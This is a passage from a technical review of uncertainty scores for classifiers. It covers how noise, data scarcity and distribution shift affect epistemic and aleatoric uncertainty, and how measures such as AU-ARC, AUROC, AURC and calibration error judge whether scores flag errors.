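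A full grid, which tests every dataset size at every noise level, can show whether scarcity, noise or only their combination makes a score worse. Comparing only 200 clean cases with 50 noisy ones cannot, because size and noise change together. The largest dataset should be big enough that more cases would hardly improve accuracy. 200 cases may be too few, in which case even the top row of Detavernier and De Bock's grid contains some scarcity. The number of levels matters less. De Jong and colleagues varied dataset size and label noise to calculate a summary measure of how well a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. With four levels of each, the measure was within about 0.05 of its value with ten levels, but two or three levels were too few to distinguish the methods.

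A test on one small training set is weak evidence, because chance can affect the results as much as the feature noise being tested. With 25 training cases in a class, the estimate of a probability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.08. If the feature is binary, flipping its value with probability 0.2 lowers the 0.8 to 0.68, a change of 0.12. Sampling error can hide most of that change or nearly double it.

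Even seven draws leave a wide margin of error. Suppose rejecting uncertain predictions by one score gives higher accuracy than rejecting them by another, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across draws. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then extends 1.8 points to either side with seven draws and 0.4 points with a hundred. Computing all scores on the same draws helps, because an unusually hard training set then affects every score.

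In earlier experiments on artificial data, Detavernier and De Bock used a hundred training sets per combination, ten from each of ten shifted distributions. This design can separate chance variation between samples from chance variation between shifts. Real datasets often contain too few cases for it. The smallest in their later paper has 148. If 60% are available for training, that leaves 89, enough for N = 50 but not for N = 100, and any two random sets of 50 share 28 cases on average. Results from such overlapping sets vary less than results from sets of new patients would.

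### An illustration: entropy rejects the better prediction first

The following invented example shows how feature noise can mislead entropy even when data are unlimited. It uses naive Bayes, one of the two classifiers in the later experiments. This classifier estimates how common each class is and how common each feature value is within each class, and multiplies the results:

P(c, f) = P(c) · P(f₁ | c) · P(f₂ | c) · … 

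It then divides by the sum over all classes to obtain P(c | f). The estimates are smoothed frequencies. The estimate of P(f₁ | c) is (n(c, f₁) + α)/(n(c) + αk), where n(c) is the number of training cases in class c, n(c, f₁) is the number of those cases with the value f₁, and α is a small number that prevents probabilities of zero. With unlimited data, α makes no difference.

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally likely, and each example has four binary features that are independent within each class. One strong feature indicates the correct class 99% of the time, and three weak features each do so 80% of the time. The experimenter corrupts the training data with β = 0.2. Because the noise affects each feature separately, the features remain independent within each class, and naive Bayes learns the corrupted distribution exactly. All its epistemic error therefore comes from the shift.

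When the strong feature indicates A and all three weak ones indicate B, the true odds of A are 99 · (1/4)³ = 1.55 to 1, a probability of 0.607. The model uses the flattened probabilities, which give odds of (0.794/0.206) · (0.32/0.68)³ = 0.40 to 1. It therefore predicts B with probability 0.713 and is right 39% of the time. If one weak feature also indicates A, the model's odds of A are 1.81 to 1, so it predicts A with probability 0.645 and is right 96% of the time.

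The table covers all the possible cases, including those in which the strong feature indicates B.

| Weak features that match the strong one | Share of test cases | Model's probability for its prediction | Entropy (bits) | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.713 | 0.864 | 39% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.645 | 0.939 | 96% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 0.891 | 0.496 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 50.7% | 0.974 | 0.176 | 99.98% |

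Rejecting cases by entropy removes those with one match first, although the model predicts them much better than cases with none. Among 10,000 patients, the model makes about 128 errors. A doctor who rechecks patients in order of entropy would go through the 989 with one match, finding 38 errors, before reaching the 130 with no match, where there are 79 errors. Entropy is still useful, since these two groups make up 11% of patients and contain 92% of the errors.

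The other standard scores do no better. With two classes, the top probability and the margin give the same ranking as entropy. Bootstrap samples of unlimited data all have the same proportions, so every ensemble member is identical. The disagreement score is therefore zero for every case, and total and expected entropy equal single-model entropy. A score for unfamiliar inputs could also fail, because the pattern with no matches is about seven times as common in the corrupted training data as in the test data and would look more familiar than it should.

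The reversal depends on the amount of noise. The model starts to predict the wrong class for the cases with no matches when β exceeds about 0.007, because the strong feature only narrowly outweighs the three weak ones. Entropy still ranks the two groups correctly at β = 0.1, with 0.832 bits for no matches and 0.821 for one, but the order reverses at about β = 0.105. Other features would give other thresholds, and real classifiers have further sources of error, so the example shows only that such a reversal can happen.

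### Noise in other places

*Distance and Similarity Measures Effect on the Performance of K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2017) classifies noise by where it enters (features or classes, training or test data), how it is distributed, and how large it is. Where the noise enters determines which kind of uncertainty increases. In the next table, aleatoric uncertainty again means the uncertainty in P_test(c | f).

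| Change | Uncertainty it raises |
|---|---|
| Fewer training cases | Epistemic |
| Noise in training features only | Epistemic |
| Noise in test features only | Aleatoric and epistemic |
| The same noise in training and test features | Aleatoric |
| Noise in training labels only | Epistemic, although the model learns it as aleatoric |
| The same noise in training and test labels | Aleatoric |
| A random distribution mixed into the training distribution | Epistemic |
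| A split along a real variable, such as the hospital | Usually epistemic, and aleatoric uncertainty may rise or fall |

Noise in the test features makes the task itself less predictable, because a corrupted record contains less information about the patient. The last column of the naive Bayes example gives the accuracy of a classifier that knows the test distribution exactly, which shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this lost information.

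| Training features | Test features | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Noisy | Clean | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Clean | Noisy | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The procedure keeps the test set clean because noise there causes errors that no classifier could avoid. When only the test features are noisy, accuracy falls by 19.6 points, of which 15.7 are unavoidable and 3.9 are epistemic. A score might detect many of the resulting errors simply because it measures aleatoric uncertainty well. When the training and test features have the same noise, the classifier is less accurate than on clean test data, but its probabilities are exactly right and entropy ranks the predictions as well as any score could.

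De Jong and colleagues avoid adding noise to the training inputs. They argue that it may make the relation between features and classes either more random or only more complicated, so a rise in an aleatoric score would be hard to interpret. This is a good reason to avoid such noise when testing whether scores separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. That concern matters less when testing whether a score flags errors, because an error counts the same whatever its cause. The effect of random replacement is also simple enough to calculate. It makes the training data more random and leaves the randomness of a clean test set unchanged.

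They prefer to change training labels at random, which they treat as raising aleatoric uncertainty while leaving epistemic uncertainty stable. Toure and Stephens use label noise for the same purpose. But if the test labels stay clean, P_test does not change, so under the definition used here the noise creates a gap between P_train and P_test. The classifier learns randomness that is absent from the data it is used on.

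Label noise can also be too easy a test of ranking. Suppose the experimenter in the naive Bayes example leaves the features clean and swaps 20% of the training labels. A classifier that learns the resulting distribution exactly would estimate a 0.564 chance of A when no weak feature matches the strong one and 0.777 when one does. In both cases it would predict A, which is correct more often than not, and rejecting predictions by entropy would first remove the one more likely to be wrong. With two classes, random label swaps below 50% pull all probabilities towards one half without changing their order. They make the ranking worse only when data are scarce or the classifier cannot represent the noisy distribution.

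Detavernier and De Bock's experiments on artificial data used a different kind of shift. They drew training cases from the mixture (1 − γ)P_test + γP_shift, so each case had a probability γ of coming from P_shift, a random distribution over features and classes. They set γ to 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Unlike independent noise applied to features that are independent within each class, the mixture can change how common the classes are and create dependence between features. γ sets only an upper limit on the size of the shift, because a random P_shift may resemble P_test. This is one reason to draw several random distributions for each value of γ.

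### Splits along a real variable

Random replacement does not resemble most real changes between hospitals. A more realistic test is to train a model on some hospitals, years or regions and test it on others. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) started with splits that matched a known real situation and kept those where tuned models lost at least one percentage point of accuracy. Where no split was obvious, it used the literature to find a variable likely to change in practice. Selecting splits that cause a loss is sensible for a test of error detection, but it makes the benchmark's average loss a poor guide to how harmful shifts usually are.

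Performance losses can still be small. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested recent pretrained models for tabular data on three TableShift datasets and found performance gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. If the measure is accuracy, a gap of 0.003 means three more errors per thousand cases, which is too few to judge whether a score flags them.

A real split also makes it hard to tell what caused the errors. The new hospital may have different patients, different treatment and more ambiguous cases at once, and the experimenter has no parameter like β to vary one of these while holding the others fixed. Artificial noise is therefore better for finding out why a score fails, though a real split gives a better estimate of how often it will fail in use. The experimenter can reduce N with either method, so the scarcity part of the grid can be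 run on real splits too.

### What no score can detect without labels

The experimenter can measure the classifier's error rate because the test set includes the true classes. A new hospital that uses the classifier without knowing the true classes can't do this, because its inputs can be compatible with very different error rates. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the full distributions of the training data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions uniquely determine P_test(c | f).

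In an invented example, half of the patients at one hospital are ill, and a lab test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that predicts illness after a positive test is wrong for 20% of patients. At a second hospital, 78% of tests are positive. This higher rate has two simple explanations.

- Under covariate shift, P(ill | test result) is the same as before, 0.75 after a positive test and 0.125 after a negative one. The classifier is wrong for 22% of patients.
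- Under label shift, illness is more common but P(test result | ill) and P(test result | healthy) are unchanged. For 78% of tests to be positive, 80% of patients must be ill, and the classifier is wrong for only 14%.

The classifier has become worse under one explanation and better under the other. Both explanations produce the same test results, so any score computed from those results and the classifier is also the same. Data from more patients without diagnoses would not show which explanation is right, because even the exact share of positive tests fits both. A doctor who knows that the second hospital treats an outbreak might reasonably assume label shift, but that assumption comes from outside the data.

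The limit also applies to robustness scores, which can be computed without labels but do not measure the size of the shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* constructs a particularly difficult shift. In the original data, one feature completely determines the class. After the shift, a second feature, previously irrelevant, determines how random the class is. Nothing in the original data would lead a model to use the second feature, so there is no reason to expect its scores to be higher where the new errors occur.

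Monitors that need no new labels have the same limit. Nguyen and colleagues propose one for pretrained tabular models. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while remaining correct on a fixed set of labelled cases from the original source. This is usually easier if the new batch is unlike the original data, so an unusually low loss on the labelled cases triggers an alarm. With K reference batches and a chosen level a, the false-alarm rate is at most a + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for a = 0.05 and K = 99. This bound applies to any batch whose inputs follow the original distribution, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. With these settings, the monitor will therefore miss such a change at least 94% of the time. Their theorem about detecting harmful shifts covers only extreme ones, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks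 where they estimated it, although the monitor often worked in practice.

Such successes are consistent with the proof by Garg and colleagues, which rules out a method that works for every shift but allows one that works for many common shifts. Their method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of original cases below it equals the original error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate. Across many image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works only if the relation between confidence and errors stays roughly the same, and no one can confirm this from the new inputs alone.

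Labels from the new hospital remove the need for such assumptions, and a moderate number can be enough. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that give a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. The set should contain the true class for at least, say, 90% of the cases in every class. They prove that, without such labels, any method that guarantees this under unrestricted shift must sometimes give unnecessarily large sets. With two classes and 95% confidence in the guarantee, their procedure needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class from the new hospital. If a class has fewer, the procedure must include that class in every patient's set.

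## How to measure whether a score flags errors

To test an uncertainty score, an experimenter needs to know the score for each test case and whether the prediction was right. The experimenter then sorts the cases from most to least uncertain. If the score flags errors, they appear near the start of the list. Several measures summarise how near the start the errors are, and these measures can rank the same scores differently.

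### The accuracy-rejection curve

Detavernier and De Bock draw an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate a classifier is on the cases that remain after a doctor takes over the most uncertain ones.

1. Sort the test cases from most to least uncertain. (For margins and robustness scores, the lowest value comes first.)
2. Calculate the accuracy on all the cases.
3. Remove the first case and calculate the accuracy on the rest.
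4. Repeat step 3 until one case remains.
5. Plot the accuracy against the share of cases removed.

The AU-ARC is the mean of all these accuracies. The next table ranks the same ten predictions, three of which are wrong, by two invented scores. The first score ranks the errors 1st, 2nd and 4th, and the second ranks them 2nd, 5th and 7th.

| Cases rejected | Accuracy with the first score | Accuracy with the second score |
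|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all ten (AU-ARC) | 0.921 | 0.805 |

Rejecting cases in random order leaves accuracy at 0.70 on average, so a useless score has an AU-ARC of about 0.70 here. A perfect ordering, with the errors in places 1 to 3, has an AU-ARC of 0.935.

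AU-ARC is the expected accuracy if every rejection rate is equally likely, which is true for few users. A hospital that can recheck one patient in ten needs only the second row of the table. In that row, the second score gives lower accuracy than no rejection, because it rejects a correct prediction.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Three errors and seven right predictions form 21 pairs of one error and one right prediction. The first score puts one pair in the wrong order (the error in place 4 and the right prediction in place 3), so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.952. The second score ranks the three errors above six, four and three right predictions, so its AUROC is 13/21, or 0.619. A tied pair counts as half, and random scores have an average AUROC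 of 0.5.

Many papers plot selective risk, the error rate of the accepted predictions, against coverage, the share of predictions accepted. "Coverage" also has another meaning, discussed below. If both areas are simple averages as above, the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) is one minus the AU-ARC, or 0.079 for the first score and 0.195 for the second. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is also better everywhere. AUROC and AURC can therefore disagree about two scores for the same predictions only when the curves cross.

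Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ordering. It is 0.014 for the first score and 0.131 for the second. Rabanser and Papernot note that excess AURC equals the area between the accuracy curve and its upper bound. The bound is 1 until the share of predictions accepted exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy. Above that share, some accepted predictions must be wrong even with a perfect ordering, and the bound is the overall accuracy divided by the share accepted.

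An AUROC of 1 is usually out of reach because some errors are due to chance. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 65% on the other half, a score equal to the true probability of an error would have an AUROC of only 0.73, and no score based on the same features could do better. A moderate AUROC can therefore mean that the task is noisy and the score is as good as possible.

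### Lower accuracy can look like worse ranking

AU-ARC rises with both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. The next table adds a less accurate model, which is right on five of ten cases.

| Errors | Accuracy | AU-ARC | AUROC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, in places 1, 2 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| Three, in places 2, 5 and 7 | 0.70 | 0.805 | 0.619 | 0.131 | 0.55 |
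| Three, in random order (average) | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.235 | 1 |
| Five, in places 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Five, in random order (average) | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.323 | 1 |

The less accurate model's predictions are perfectly ordered, but its AU-ARC is 0.823, below the first score's 0.921. If distribution shift turned the first row into the fourth, AU-ARC would fall by 0.098 even though the score had become better at finding errors. A fall in AU-ARC under shift therefore combines the effect of lower accuracy with that of any change in the ranking.

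Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh observed this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). As they corrupted the test images more heavily, accuracy fell below 25% and the area under the accuracy curve fell with it, but the error-detection AUROC hardly changed. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, all three fell, so the area alone would not have shown the difference between the two datasets.

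Excess AURC removes only part of the effect of accuracy. It is 0.235 for a random ordering of three errors and 0.323 for a random ordering of five, although both orderings are equally useless. Traub, Bungert and colleagues criticise it for this reason in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Normalised AURC divides the excess by the difference between a random and a perfect ordering, so it is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 1 for a random one. AUROC does not have this problem, but it does not reward making fewer errors. In the ImageNet experiments, two methods that train networks to output a distribution over class probabilities had the best AUROC for errors, but they lost their advantage in the area under the accuracy curve because their predictions were less accurate.

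The simplest precaution is to compare scores within one condition, on the same classifier's predictions. Accuracy is then the same for every score, so it cannot affect their ranking, but it can still affect the size of the gaps between them. The AU-ARCs of a perfect and a random ordering differ by 0.09 when one of ten predictions is wrong and by 0.235 when three are. Detavernier and De Bock find that the gap between robustness scores and uncertainty scores widens as data become scarcer and noisier, but part of the widening may come from the larger number of errors.

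### Confident errors and costly errors

AU-ARC depends heavily on the few most confident predictions, because they are rejected last and make up a growing share of the remaining cases as the rejection rate rises. Among ten predictions, an error in the most confident one lowers AU-ARC by 0.29, compared with 0.01 for an error in the least confident one.

A single confident error can decide which of two models has the higher AU-ARC. Suppose each model makes ten predictions, ranked from least to most confident. One model makes errors in places 1 and 10, and the other in places 5, 6 and 7. The first model has higher accuracy (0.80 against 0.70) and AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but a lower AU-ARC (0.697 against 0.741). Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, where a few confident errors among 446 decided the comparison. The images in question were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the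 classifier's predictions were not clearly wrong.

They propose to average a different quantity over the rejection rates: accepted errors as a share of all cases, including the rejected ones. With accuracy a, the resulting area (AUGRC) is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

A lower area is better, and the area always falls when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. It is 0.100 for the model with two errors and 0.165 for the model with three. On five of six image datasets, replacing AURC with this measure changed which three of thirteen scores ranked highest. Heavy weight on confident errors can still be appropriate, for example when a hospital wants to automate only the most confident tenth of its diagnoses and so needs to avoid errors in that tenth.

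All these measures count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC cannot distinguish two systems whose errors are in the same places but differ in severity, and that the system with the better AURC can be the less useful one. In the first ordering above, the error in place 4 might be a false alarm or a missed cancer. AU-ARC is 0.921 either way, but in the second case a doctor who rechecks only the first three patients would miss the cancer. Rare classes cause a related problem, since a model that never predicts a disease with 2% prevalence is 98% accurate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any loss, so an experimenter can give missed cases more weight.

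### Calibration and coverage

Ranking measures use only the order of the scores. This makes them suitable for comparing entropy with robustness scores, which are not probabilities, but they do not measure calibration. The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

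ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose the ten predictions with errors in places 1, 2 and 4 have confidences that rise from 0.90 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. The ranking is almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.952. But the mean confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the single-bin ECE is 0.245. A doctor who rechecks every prediction with a confidence below 0.85 would recheck none of them and miss all three errors.

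ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. In the same example, it is 0.275 with two bins of five predictions each and 0.303 with one bin per prediction. It is also too high in small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions with a confidence of 0.80, their accuracy will differ from 0.80 by 0.07 on average, just by chance. A 40% test split of the smallest dataset that Detavernier and De Bock use contains 59 cases, which leaves about six for each of ten bins.

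Proper scoring rules do not use bins. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) define them in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* as losses whose expected value is lowest when the model states the true probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome) are the usual examples. If the true probability of disease is 0.75, a model that states 0.75 has an expected log loss of 0.811 bits, which is the entropy of the outcome. A model that states 0.95 has an expected log loss of 1.136 bits, and the extra 0.325 bits are due to its overconfidence. Both models predict disease and are right equally often. Traub and colleagues object that such losses mix ranking with calibration, so a change in the loss does not show which one changed.

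Hofman and colleagues also prove that the best order for rejecting predictions depends on the loss the user wants to reduce. For accuracy, the best order is by true probability of error, highest first. One minus the top probability would therefore be the ideal score if the model's probabilities were right, and entropy could do worse with three or more classes.

Coverage also means the share of true values that fall inside a model's prediction intervals or sets. Like calibration, coverage in this sense measures scale. For example, a regression model with normally distributed errors might have 90% intervals that are correct for every patient, wide for some and narrow for others. Halving every interval lowers coverage to 59%, but the widths identify the least certain forecasts just as well because their order is unchanged. Giving every patient an interval of the same width can restore 90% coverage,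 but the widths then don't indicate which forecasts are poor.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Many researchers instead test uncertainty scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They mix ordinary test cases with inputs from a different source and measure the AUROC for telling the two apart. This is convenient because it requires no labels, only a record of where each input came from. But a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, so this AUROC does not directly measure how well a score flags errors.

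The two tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A model misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients from its own hospital and 30 of 100 from another. A score that gives every patient from the other hospital the same high value, and every patient from the model's own hospital the same low value, has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs but only 0.57 for detecting errors. A score that gives the 50 misdiagnosed patients one high value and everyone else one low value has an AUROC of 1 for detecting errors but only 0.55 for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

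Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs, because it measures uncertainty about which label fits an image rather than about where the image came from. In their experiments, ordinary photographs for which several labels were correct had high uncertainty. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores such as entropy also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even for inputs that remain unfamiliar, and in their test detection became worse with more data. The argument about epistemic uncertainty assumes that familiar data eventually determine the whole model. In Young's example of the hidden bit, they never do, and a correct epistemic score would stay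 high.

They also question the goal of flagging images as different, since it is usually better for a model to read images from another hospital's scanner correctly than to flag them. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on ordinary images with a changed appearance.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that operators need to know when a system has left the conditions for which they have evidence that it is safe. A low error rate measured under other conditions doesn't provide that evidence. Also, if an input belongs to none of the model's classes, any class the model predicts is wrong, so detecting such an input also detects an error.

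Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that researchers should test the detection of unfamiliar inputs and of wrong predictions together. Their system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another indicates that the prediction is right. They trained one network in the standard way and another on images patched together from two photographs. The second network was better at detecting handwritten digits among everyday objects, but worse at separating its own errors from its correct predictions. The joint measure favoured the standard network. This measure counts every accepted unfamiliar input as a failure, which is reasonable for digits shown to a classifier of objects but not for patients from another hospital, most of whom the model may diagnose correctly. One version of the measure also uses the pair of thresholds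 that works best on the test data, which a user would have no way to find.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the disagreement between the tests is unavoidable. The ideal score for finding unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of an input's probability in the new source to its probability in the old one. This ratio does not depend on the classifier's predictions or on how serious its errors are. The ideal score for rejecting errors is the probability of an error. The paper also proposes a test for epistemic scores based on regret, the part of the error probability that the best possible classifier would avoid.

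With three or more classes, regret and error probability can rank cases differently. Suppose three diagnoses are almost equally likely for one patient, so the model and the best classifier would each be wrong with probability 0.60. For a second patient, the model is wrong with probability 0.55 and the best classifier with probability 0.45. Rejecting the first prediction prevents more errors, but only the second could improve with more training data. Measuring regret requires the true class probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues estimated from images that many people had labelled. When they compared fourteen methods, some that ranked near the top in one test ranked near the bottom in another.

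A doctor who wants to catch misdiagnoses should look at the error test, and good results in OOD detection are weak evidence about how a score will do on it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did worse at finding errors. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the method best at recognising corrupted ImageNet images could not separate right from wrong predictions on uncorrupted ones.

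### What to report

The most useful figure is the accuracy at the rejection rate the user will apply, reported next to the accuracy without rejection. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) give accuracies at rejection rates of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, and the best score depends on the rate. For generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, total entropy had the highest mean accuracy at 10% rejection. At 90%, the disagreement score had a mean accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 87.8% for total entropy. An AU-ARC alone would not show this change. AUROC or normalised AURC should also be reported when comparing conditions with different accuracy.

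Every reported figure needs a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06 if the test set contains 80 errors among 400 cases, but ±0.17 if it contains 10 among 200. Resampling the test cases, as Traub and colleagues did 500 times, shows how much the result depends on which cases are in the test set. Measuring how much it depends on the training set requires training on repeated draws of the training data. A report should give the number of draws and an interval for the difference in performance between two scores on the same draws.

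Tied scores also need a stated rule. They are common in tables with few features, where many patients have identical records. If all ten predictions in the earlier example had the same score, the AU-ARC could be anywhere from 0.371 to 0.935, depending on the order in which the software listed them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this fault in one widely used program. Another program set the error rate to zero wherever ties prevented it from accepting fewer cases, which favoured scores with many ties among the most confident cases. Rejecting tied cases together or averaging over random orders avoids the dependence on listing order.

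If users will apply a fixed threshold or read the probabilities directly, the evaluation also needs to measure calibration or coverage under the shift. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. It also recommends comparing methods using the same amount of computation, since part of the advantage of an ensemble of ten networks may come from ten times as much training.

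## Whether the scores rise as training data shrink

A hospital that rechecks every patient whose score is above a fixed threshold needs scores to be higher when the model has learned from less data. An experimenter can test whether they are by training the same kind of model on smaller and smaller training sets and recording the average score on one fixed test set. As the training set shrinks, the disagreement score should rise, but expected entropy should stay roughly level because the true aleatoric uncertainty of the test cases doesn't change.

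In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, an influential early study, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks with dropout on a quarter, half and all of an image dataset. Epistemic uncertainty fell each time the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no clear trend. Later studies tried more dataset sizes and methods and found less regular results.

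### What theory predicts

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that one more training case cannot raise the disagreement score on average if the ensemble members represent the exact Bayesian posterior. The average weights each possible outcome of the new case by its predicted probability. The expected fall in the score equals the mutual information between the new case's outcome and the outcome to be predicted, which is never negative.

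A single surprising case can still raise the score. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that one in twenty patients of some kind is ill, and 5% to the hypothesis that nineteen in twenty are. The disagreement score is 0.17 bits. If the next patient is ill, the two hypotheses become equally probable and the score rises to 0.71 bits. If the next patient is healthy, it drops to 0.01 bits. The model gives illness a probability of 9.5%, so on average the score falls to 0.08 bits after one more patient.

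For large training sets, theory also predicts how fast the score should change. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the disagreement score for one case, in natural units, is approximately

(1/2n) Σ σ_k²/p_k.

Here n is the number of training cases, p_k is the true probability of class k, and σ_k²/n is the variance of the estimate of p_k. The formula assumes that the model has the right form and that its parameters can be identified from the data. It simplifies to d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters, when averaged over test cases from the training distribution. In the earlier Beta illustration with 98 patients, d is 1 and the formula gives 0.007 bits, which matches the exact value.

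Halving the training set should therefore double the average score, and adding parameters to the model should raise it. Label noise should make no difference as long as the model can represent the noisy probabilities, because d/(2n) does not depend on it. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, and neural networks do not meet its assumptions. It is still useful for comparison because it predicts the size of the change.

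### How regularly the disagreement score rises

Fellaji and colleagues trained small networks on nested subsets of the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The subsets ranged from 0.5% of the training images to all of them. The average disagreement score should fall at each step to the next larger subset, and the table gives the percentage of steps at which it did.

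| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. Label smoothing trains a network to give every class a little probability, even when the label is certain. A conflictual ensemble, described below, is the remedy Fellaji and colleagues propose.

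A score that only fluctuated at random would fall at about half of the steps, so the deep ensemble's 42% on CIFAR-10 is no evidence that it responds to scarcity. But the percentage ignores the size of each change, so a curve that falls steeply at first and then wavers slightly could get the same percentage as one with no trend.

De Jong and colleagues retrained each model on seven different fractions of the training data and correlated its average uncertainty score with its error rate, using a measure that gives large changes more weight. The disagreement score rose with the error rate in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and method. For deep ensembles, the correlation was at least 0.93 on all four datasets, including CIFAR-10. The exception was a variant of dropout applied to recordings of brain activity, where the correlation was −0.89.

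The two results for deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 seem to conflict, perhaps partly because the networks were trained differently. De Jong and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Fellaji and colleagues trained only the last layers, on features from a network already trained on other images, so all the members shared most of their processing. When de Jong and colleagues tested three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the disagreement score was much lower overall, and its correlation with the error rate was only about 0.73. Shared pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because the SVHN networks also used pretrained features and did much better.

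Even when the correlation is high, the score may not rise enough. Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on 1% to 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The disagreement score generally fell as data were added, but it was already low with the smallest training sets, even though those models made many errors. The Laplace approximation on MNIST came closest to the expected pattern.

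In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) found a similar shortfall in predictive entropy. He trained networks on between 1 and 5,000 images per class, with five draws for each size. For most methods, entropy rose steadily as the training set shrank. But after training on small sets, most methods were badly calibrated on test images, though well calibrated on the training images. For one method, which measures the distance from an image to the centre of each class, entropy peaked at around 50 images per class and was lower with fewer.

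### Training length can reverse the result

Expected entropy should stay level as training data shrink, but in most tests it changes, rising in some studies and falling in others. In three of the four cases Wimmer and colleagues examined, it was highest with the smallest training sets. De Jong and colleagues usually found the opposite. For their deep ensembles, the correlation between expected entropy and the error rate was between −0.76 and −0.97, so the ensemble members became more confident as data became scarcer and errors more common.

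The length of training may explain much of this conflict. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on small training sets, which let each network fit its few examples closely and make confident predictions. When they instead used 100 passes for every size on a simple artificial dataset, the networks trained on little data learned boundaries that were too simple, and their estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose. An underfitted network's estimate of noise can therefore include uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

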